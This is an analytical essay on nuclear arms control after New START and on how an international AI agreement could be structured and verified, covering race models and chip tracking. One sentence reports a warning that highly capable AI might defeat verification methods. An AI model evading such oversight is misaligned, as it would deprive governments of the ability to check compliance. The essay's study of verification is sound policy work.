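New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, a news outlet reported early that day that the American and Russian governments had agreed to act in good faith for six months while they discussed an update. Later that day, Trump announced that he would not extend the treaty and wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that the United States was now free to expand its forces if the president chose. The United States has about 1,900 warheads in storage, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START*.

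*No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision. It argues that Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty in 2023, so continuing to observe it would have bound only the United States, which might soon face two nuclear equals. *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (Weaver, 2026) counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin.

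These are good reasons not to rely on Putin's promise for long, but weaker reasons to refuse a one-year pause. China was not going to catch up in a year, and the United States could have kept its stored warheads ready in case Russia cheated. Schneider's point about one-sided restraint is also somewhat weaker here, because Putin's offer was conditional on the United States doing the same. The two governments could have used the year to negotiate, though judging by how the United States handled replying to the offer, they might well have wasted it.

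### The Shenzhen declaration

Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently at Trump's insistence, when Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, which Xinhua published, has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, which is two sentences long, the leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's principle that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

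The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and names nobody to lead it. It contains no limits or cuts, and no commitment to exchange data, accept inspections or announce missile launches. It does not mention missile defence, nuclear testing or AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

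The three leaders' Shenzhen text omits an earlier commitment to the aim of a world without nuclear weapons. The 2022 statement by the five recognised nuclear powers had included that aim, as Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The five-power talks already provide a forum for discussing nuclear risks, but they have produced little.

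China's position may have moved slightly. In remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi repeated China's long-standing call for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, but not its usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. He may have been signalling flexibility, or only avoiding an argument with his guests.

Trump's account suggests that China still wanted the United States to cut its arsenal. He told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would "reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons". If he reported this accurately, China had set a specific condition, which is at least a basis for bargaining. But the United States could not easily meet it in a deal with China alone, because a cut of 2,000 would leave it with 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly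 three times China's 620 but well under half of Russia's 4,400. Russia would have to cut too, and it has its own conditions.

### What each government wants to protect

China calls three-way limits "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Britain and France set a good precedent for this position in the 1980s, when they stayed out of superpower talks on similar grounds, with American support. China can also argue that its arsenal should not threaten a country that does not attack it with nuclear weapons, because it has promised never to use them first, though its rivals cannot verify that promise.

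China's concern about inspections is just as serious. By American estimates, it has loaded more than 100 of its 320 new silos, but an attacker cannot be sure which ones. Destroying all 320 would take 640 warheads, at two per silo. If China had to declare where each missile was, as New START required, an attacker could ignore the empty silos and might need only about 200. The Soviet Union and the United States gave up less when they exchanged such lists, because each had many more warheads than China does on submarines that the other could not find.

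China's case for staying out of limits gets weaker as its arsenal grows. A state with 290 warheads can reasonably say its arsenal is too small to matter, but a state with 1,000 would find that harder. The white paper gives no number for its "minimum level", so other governments cannot tell when China would regard its arsenal as large enough.

For the Russian view, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once headed the defence ministry's treaty department. Buzhinsky called New START "the ideal" and said that arms control should be "an agreement between equals". He argued that if China had to take part, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. He also worried that inspections would be unequal, and asked whether Britain would get to inspect the whole Russian arsenal if Russia could inspect Britain's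 "three-and-a-half nuclear submarines".

Russia's other objection is that it would gain little from a Chinese signature. According to Buzhinsky, Russia deters the United States, Britain and France, the United States deters Russia and China, and China deters the United States and India. Russia does not regard China as an enemy, so it would be accepting limits and inspections from China to ease an American worry. The American analyst Kroenig thinks the long border and old hostility between Russia and China could one day revive their rivalry, but Russian planners evidently do not expect that soon.

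The complaint about Britain and France is stronger for deployed warheads than for total stockpiles. The United States, Britain and France together have 2,170 deployed warheads, while Russia has 1,796. In total stockpiles Russia is slightly ahead, with 4,400 against 4,215, but many of the extra Russian weapons are short-range ones that New START never covered.

Washington's main concern is having to deter Russia and China at the same time. The Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy calls this a "simultaneity problem". Nicolò Fasola, an analyst at RAND Europe, told Newsweek that the concern extends to nuclear weapons, because Russia and China do not need to hold back forces to deter each other. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (2024), a pair of papers by Weaver and Woolf, Weaver concludes that the United States may need more deployed warheads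 than the 1,550 New START allowed, as well as new sea-launched cruise missiles.

American planners can reach that conclusion without trying to match the two arsenals combined. As Kroenig describes it, they list the targets that matter in each rival country, assign warheads to each, and add up the total. Assigning two warheads to each of 320 new Chinese silos would add 640, about 41 per cent of the New START limit. The United States could instead stop targeting silos or accept that some would survive, though Kroenig rejects both options as risky. The number of warheads it needs therefore depends on its choice of strategy as well as on what China builds.

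### Three possible ceilings

The table illustrates the disagreement by applying three kinds of ceiling to the usable stockpiles of January 2026 (3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and 620 for China). The equal ceiling is about the number of warheads the Defense Department expects China to have in 2030. The proportional ceiling cuts each stockpile by a fifth.

| Ceiling | United States | Russia | China | Russia and China together | Likely to reject it |
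|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | United States, Russia |
| Proportional | 2,960 | 3,520 | 496 | 4,016 | China, and Russia unless Britain and France count |
| Freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 5,020 | China, and probably the United States |

Under the equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads, the United States would give up 2,700 warheads and Russia 3,400, while China could add 380. The United States would then face two rivals with a combined total twice its own, and Russia would face 1,515 warheads in the three NATO arsenals. A ceiling of 3,700 would spare the United States any cuts, but it would let China expand its arsenal to six times its current size and allow Russia and China a combined 7,400 warheads. China might like either ceiling, but it would still have to admit inspectors.

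Proportional cuts would require China to give up 124 warheads and accept a sixth of the American total. Losing 124 would matter more to China than losing 740 would to the United States, because China's small arsenal is more vulnerable to a first strike. Russia would have slightly more warheads than the United States, Britain and France combined, but would object if Britain and France were free to build more.

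Russia would give up the least under a freeze. China would have to stop expanding with most of its new silos empty. The United States would keep its lead over China, but it would lose the option of expanding and would have to trust a Chinese warhead count it could not check. If inspectors could verify China's total only to within 100 warheads, the error could equal 16 per cent of the Chinese stockpile but less than 3 per cent of the American one.

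According to Hvylya's *No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once*, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution say that Washington cannot let Russia and China each match it, and that those two will not accept a combined total below the American one. These conditions rule out equal ceilings, but on current numbers the freeze and the proportional cut meet both, so a three-power ceiling is arithmetically possible. The larger obstacle is that China is far behind and does not want to stay there.

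If China catches up with the United States and Russia, the three arsenals will be more equal, but it will be harder to match two rivals at once. The naval treaties between the wars gave Japan concessions in return for accepting a smaller fleet, and a similar bargain today might offer China limits on American missile defences.

### Whether three powers are less stable than two

Krepinevich argues in his 2022 essay that nuclear parity among three states would be unstable. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,550 warheads, he argues, the United States and Russia could not both match their rivals' combined arsenals. He also argues that the United States would need more warheads to retaliate. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving warheads were enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If the United States had 400 left after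 a Chinese attack and used them on China, it would have none left to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving warheads, which Krepinevich thinks would arguably require an arsenal twice as large.

This second calculation assumes that the same share of the arsenal survives whatever its size. In Krepinevich's example, 400 out of 1,550 weapons survive, or about 26 per cent. If the United States protected its forces well enough for 52 per cent to survive, it would have about 800 left after an attack without building any more. Krepinevich accepts that submarines at sea might provide this protection, but notes that they must eventually return to port. He also recommends putting one warhead on each land-based missile, so that an attacker would use up more weapons than it destroyed.

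He worries most about a crisis. Attacking one rival would leave a state weaker against the other, which should discourage an attack. But a government that believes it is about to be attacked must choose between firing first and losing part of its arsenal while still facing a second armed rival. That second rival could make waiting seem more dangerous. This is plausible, though it is hard to know how much it would add to the same fear between two states, which the United States and the Soviet Union survived for decades.

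Kroenig looks at what the United States, Russia and China have built and finds that since the Cold War they have mostly not been reacting to one another's nuclear weapons. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers because they are old, and it has not copied Russia's nuclear torpedoes or nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia began modernising before either of the others expanded. China kept a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, which is strong evidence that states do not automatically match their rivals.

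He allows some exceptions. In 2018 the United States planned a low-yield submarine warhead and a nuclear cruise missile in response to Russian short-range weapons, and Russia's more exotic weapons seem to be a response to American missile defences. The second exception is a large one, because two states are racing if one builds warheads in response to the other's interceptors, even though neither is copying the other. China's build-up would be another example if Zhang is right about its motives.

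Kroenig's recommendations also fit poorly with his history. He thinks the United States will probably have to enlarge its arsenal because of China, a kind of reaction that he finds has been rare. He argues that a race would still be better than a failure of deterrence. The centre that published his paper lists the US Defense Department and Northrop Grumman, which makes American nuclear missiles and bombers, among the supporters of its work on nuclear forces, but says they had no influence on the content. Kroenig's history is still the better guide to how governments have behaved, though Krepinevich's account is more useful for judging what could happen if they started planning against two equal rivals. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* shows how close American thinking is to such planning. It denies that an arms race has begun but recommends a larger and more varied American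 arsenal.

Krepinevich also warns that low limits could encourage more countries to compete. India or Pakistan might see 1,550 warheads as within reach, and even an arsenal of 500 would complicate everyone's planning. He suggests, as one possible answer, that the three leading powers deploy about 6,000 warheads each. That would add about 14,400 warheads to their current deployed total, a huge danger to accept to discourage rivals that have fewer than 200 each.

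### Missile defence and smaller agreements

Russia and China have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, as a threat to strategic stability. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told Newsweek she expected both to raise it in any future talks. Zhang thinks the size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons Washington builds. A limit on interceptors might therefore do more to slow China's build-up than demanding fewer warheads. But the United States left the ABM Treaty to defend itself against North Korea and Iran, and North Korea now has about 60 warheads. A system large enough to stop 60 would worry China much more than one that could stop ten, so North Korea's arsenal makes it harder for the United States, Russia and China to agree on limits.

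The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* proposes separate tracks, with verified limits between the United States and Russia and a dialogue with China that might lead to limits later. Russia would not have to bargain with China, and China would not have to join a treaty designed for much larger arsenals. But the United States has to deter both rivals with the same arsenal. If it agreed with Russia to a limit of 1,550 warheads and China then reached 1,500, the United States would want the limit raised. A clause allowing an increase would have the same weakness as Gorbachev's 1985 offer on missiles in Asia, because a country outside the treaty could change the limit by building more weapons. Kroenig suggests setting a higher American-Russian ceiling from the start, which would avoid the clause but allow more weapons.

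Governments could also agree on inspections before numerical limits. Albertson favours an American-Russian treaty built around inspections and shared information, with no numerical limits. Putin offered limits without inspections. Under Albertson's treaty, each side would know what forces the other had, and both would be free to respond to China. But Russia might find it harder to accept, because it regards information about its forces as something to trade.

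The smallest step would be for each country to announce its missile launches in advance, so that nobody mistook a test for an attack. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Announcing such a launch reveals little, because other countries' satellites and radars can see it anyway. Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange launch notices in 1988, and Moscow and Beijing did so in 2009, but Washington and Beijing have no such agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) makes nine proposals, six of them for transparency and confidence-building, and notes that China and the United States would have to create a channel for exchanging notifications. None of the three countries would have to accept a ratio between arsenals or admit inspectors. Such notices make an accidental war less likely but would not stop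 anyone from building more weapons.

Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all freeze their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to them. Including Britain and France would meet part of Russia's complaint. Satellites could check much of a freeze on silos and submarines, as they did in 1972, so China could avoid intrusive inspections at first. A freeze that counted silos would have a better chance of attracting China, but it would let China put some 220 more missiles in silos it has already dug. With one warhead on each, China would have about 840 warheads in all. A freeze that counted missiles would have a better chance of satisfying the United States, but someone would have to look inside the silos to verify it.

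Nelson and O'Hanlon would go further, replacing the old model of equal binding ceilings with an arrangement among the same five countries that India, Pakistan and Israel could join later, according to Hvylya's *New nuclear arms framework requires India, Pakistan and Israel at the table*. This takes into account that China also plans against India, and it partly answers Buzhinsky's objection. But verification would take more work, since eight members monitoring one another would need 56 monitoring relationships, and India and Pakistan would bring in the dispute that has blocked the fissile-material treaty.

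Gottemoeller had suggested something more modest on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting. The three presidents could commit to pursue disarmament talks as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without ceilings or a timetable, and leave the technical work to officials. She thought it would be "a very positive step" for Xi to commit China to work with the other two on nuclear stability. The declaration achieved part of this, since Xi agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the three leaders did not commit to disarmament talks.

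## How many players an AI agreement would have

Each government that met in Shenzhen owned its nuclear weapons, so it was clear who would have to accept a limit. With AI, the number of players depends on what an agreement would restrain. Two governments could together stop nearly all the largest training runs. But many companies conduct those runs, and anyone with a few powerful computers can adapt a model that one of these companies has published.

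### Two governments, many companies

The company counts in the table come from *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models; *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026); and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which reports a Stanford analysis.

| Who counts as a player | How many |
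|---|---|
| Governments hosting the leading developers | 2 (the United States and China) |
| Companies competing for first place, November 2026 | 3, all American |
| Companies scoring above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | 6 (four American, two Chinese) |
| Chinese institutions producing state-of-the-art models | At least 12 |
| People and groups able to adapt a published model | Unknown |

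The number of governments is the most stable of these counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and Britain, so the British government could reasonably ask to be a party to an agreement too.

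The list of frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the most capable level, changes much faster. Only two companies had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index in early June 2026, but six did by mid-July. Google was not among the six, but by late November Gul counted it as one of three companies at the frontier, with Anthropic and OpenAI. If negotiators chose the members of an agreement from a ranking, their list would probably be out of date before the members signed.

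How far behind the Chinese companies were in late 2026 is uncertain, but the available figures support a lag of between one month and nine. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 56 for the best model available to the public a month earlier. That suggests a very short lag. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could widen to nine months because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March, but this measures users' ratings and cannot be converted into months.

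The differences in computing power are much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch roughly estimates that the American company xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Yet the two models scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. Counting only the companies with the most computing power would therefore leave out some that are close behind in capability.

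The last row of the table exists because of open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers prepare their models for questions they can see.

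People can use open-weight models without being able to train one. In November 2025 a developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two high-end Mac desktops, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese one, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

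An agreement that limited the largest training runs could at first leave out people who only use published models, much as Washington and Moscow left Britain and France out of their nuclear agreements. An agreement to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to include them, because a published model may already be good enough to carry out such attacks.

### Governments answering for their companies

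A government can reduce the number of parties by taking responsibility for the companies on its territory. The treaty is then between states, which use their own laws to make their companies comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers private factories in this way. Six companies monitoring one another would have 30 monitoring relationships, while two governments would have two, although each would also have to police its own industry.

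In June 2026 the US government showed it could make a leading developer withdraw a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Four days later Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first but described it as "currently unavailable". The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

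This is good evidence that Washington can act quickly against a large American company, but much weaker evidence that it could carry out an AI treaty. The order kept customers from using two finished models for 19 days. A limit on development would have to stop companies from training new ones, which is harder for outsiders to see. The order also applied to only one company. Four others released models between 8 and 16 July, and Anthropic's lead on the index fell from four points to one. Finally, the government was acting for its own reasons, and it might be less willing to hold back its leading company if China stood to benefit.

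The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access. If it had published the weights, customers would have kept their copies.

China's government would have more companies to watch. Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers, some with unlikely origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026. The Chinese government has more direct power over companies than the American government does, but it can only give orders to developers it knows about. American negotiators would want evidence that Beijing knew what all its companies were doing. Chinese negotiators might worry that an American court or the next president would lift the restrictions on American companies.

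### Chips as a brake on newcomers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs many of the most capable chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced production machines. A few governments can therefore make it hard for a newcomer to enter. Some of these governments, such as the Dutch, do not host a leading AI developer. An agreement might therefore need two governments to restrain their companies and several more to control exports.

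In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They think the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries. They want the two governments to lead a coalition that tracks new chips and keeps them from countries outside the agreement.

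The gap may be shorter than two years. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, roughly level with an American model from October 2024. That would put France about seven months behind. But the margin of error is wide, and at the low end Mistral's model was no better than GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Getting chips would probably delay a newcomer more than building a data centre would. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country that is outside an agreement and has enough chips but has only begun to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months.

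Three developments weaken control over chips. The first is that China is learning to do without American ones. According to Gul, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The United States and its allies could therefore no longer enforce an agreement without China's help, though one might still be possible, because China could restrict exports of its own chips too.

Training is also getting cheaper. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, the cost of the chips would fall from about $310 million to $12 million. Many more organisations could afford that, and inspectors would find the purchase harder to notice. The actual rate of decline is uncertain,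 and published training costs are a poor guide to it. CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking but could not verify it.

A newcomer can download an open-weight model and improve it instead of training one from scratch. Export controls can limit how much further the newcomer gets, but they cannot take away the model it already has.

### When an extra team raises the risk

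An agreement would be harder to reach with more developers, but it is less clear that more developers would make an unrestrained race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the effect on danger with a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ.
2. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
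3. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 and scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, but it would have been 10 per cent if the more capable team had won.

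The larger µ is, the less a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If µ is 5, it helps a fifth as much as that.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because a rival's AI would have been just as likely to succeed. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to the chance of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

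s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter. Better relations can offset this. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as careful as two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

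| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. Adding teams makes each one less careful, but also makes a strong team more likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5, the second effect is larger once µ is above about 3.8, so five teams are safer than two.

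When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.4 (0.2/0.5). The average lead among n teams is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the maximum possible capability, so each added team shrinks the average lead and always increases the danger.

AI in 2026 is probably closest to this last case, because companies can see how their rivals' released models perform. In July the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index came from three different companies and were only three points apart. Companies know less about their rivals' unreleased models, and nobody knows how much work remains before the kind of AI that the model describes is built.

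The result depends heavily on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. If customers will not buy unsafe systems, or if safety research also makes models more useful, a team gains less by skipping precautions. Another assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. If a small lead only improved a team's odds of winning, a team that learned the race was close would have less reason to cut safety.

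Another assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, may understate the danger of extra teams. If every developer instead had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 4 per cent with two developers and about 10 per cent with five, even if none of them cut precautions to win.

The model is also a poor argument against transparency between governments. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities generally adds to the danger, but the teams in their model can use it only to race. Under an agreement, a government could use the same information to check whether its rival was complying. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

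### Close rivals and capable laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concentrates on the gap between rivals. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

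The danger often comes from a state that is behind but still has a chance of winning. In one example, a laggard that deploys the only version it has runs an 11 per cent risk of causing a disaster. If it first catches up with the leader, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent risk. When enmity is high and its current version works reasonably well, the laggard may not wait, so an unequal race is more dangerous than a close one. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little hope of winning, it holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up.

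This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team is most reckless when the runner-up is close. But teams in that model choose a level of safety only once, while states in the later model can wait and learn. A state that catches up has a better chance of winning safely, which gives it a reason to be patient.

Stafford and colleagues also modeled a race among three states. When enmity or the usefulness of the laggards' technology was low, one leader and two laggards were the safest combination. When both were high, a three-way tie was safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard could be safer than either. They suspect, but did not prove, that adding more close competitors would raise the risk, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

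Chinese developers in 2026 look like capable laggards. If relations are bad enough, chip controls that keep China several months behind could be more dangerous than either letting it catch up or leaving it far behind. This is a reason to worry about the controls but not a strong case for ending them, because nobody can measure enmity or disaster risk well enough to know which situation applies. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

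Small improvements in safety can also backfire. In an example with low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version of its AI while the chance that it causes a disaster is above about 20 per cent. If safety research lowers that chance below 17 per cent, both states deploy it.

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. The United States might therefore find it easier to make such a deal with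 France than with China.

### Why nuclear weapons were easier to count

Governments owned nuclear weapons from the start. Private contractors built missiles and ran some of the weapons plants, but they could not sell a bomb or decide to make more. A treaty among governments therefore covered everyone who could break its limits. A similar AI treaty would cover companies only if each government could control the companies in its own country.

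New nuclear powers also appeared slowly. It took 19 years to go from one to five, partly because each needed large plants to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Getting enough chips is a similar obstacle for AI developers, but published model weights have no nuclear equivalent. Unlike a state that gives away a warhead, a company can give a model to the whole world and still have it. A ban on transferring AI models would have to stop a company before it published one.

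A nuclear newcomer also stayed far behind for a long time. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, 62 years after its first test. If the leading AI companies stopped advancing, a company seven months behind that kept up its pace would reach their level in about seven months. The United States and the Soviet Union could ignore outsiders for decades, but the leading AI powers might have less than a year after making an agreement before they had to include the next competitor or find a way to stop it.

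## What AI treaty proposals take from nuclear arms control

Researchers have drafted agreements to restrain both the leading AI powers and the competitors behind them, and many of the drafts borrow from nuclear arms control. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Some cover the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when a few physicists tried to keep their results secret. Others adapt theories of deterrence, propose treaties and inspectorates, or use the rules for nuclear power stations as a guide to regulating AI companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a particularly common and heavily criticised model.

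The critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that much of it is software inspectors cannot easily see, and that private companies lead its development. They also argue that AI changes faster than international institutions do, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear bombs was clear after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition, shows them what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against treaties that lock in one country's lead. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are less help to a negotiator who wants to copy an inspection system, because AI and nuclear weapons would have to be alike in whatever the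 inspectors check.

### Finding and counting chips

Baker made the first detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification in 2023. It covered only models trained on thousands of specialised chips, and concentrated on checks built into the chips themselves. Baker compared the likely obstacles with ones that nuclear negotiators had overcome:

- Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow had told each other where their missile bases were.
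- Inspections would be expensive, but by a rough calculation they would cost no more than the inspections that states accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- AI inspectors would lack legal powers and precedents, but nuclear inspectors had also started small, with research reactors before power stations and medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, each obstacle would be no worse than one governments had already managed. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to develop affordable chip checks that protected private data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system they could expand quickly.

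Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reported that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. They no longer relied mainly on the chips, however. They described six ways to check compliance:

1. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
2. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips.
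3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
4. Employees could report violations through protected whistleblower programmes.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could use spies and intercepted communications.

In principle, each of the six methods could work alone, so a state that cheats might have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical methods until research advances. The three that rely on people could start sooner, but their success would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

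Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could similarly miss hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting rogue data centres. It also warns that highly capable AI might be able to defeat the verification methods.

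Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden site would have to be for inspectors to miss it. They think governments could monitor chips in declared facilities and track new ones from the factory, because so few companies make the chips or their parts. Only three companies, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Finding chips that are already hidden is harder.

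The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long a hidden site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one draft treaty. The calculation assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

| Chips at the site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of that size |
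| 1,000 | 23 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 8 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 4 years | Two servers |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in about three weeks while looking like an ordinary commercial building. The estimate that satellites can reliably find 10,000-chip sites rests on a single public study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government set out to hide them.

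Sales records help locate AI chips, but they don't account for enough of them to rule out hidden data centres. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each. A few dozen hidden warheads would have changed little under New START, but a single hidden data centre could matter a great deal if it trained a model that nobody else was allowed to build.

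### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

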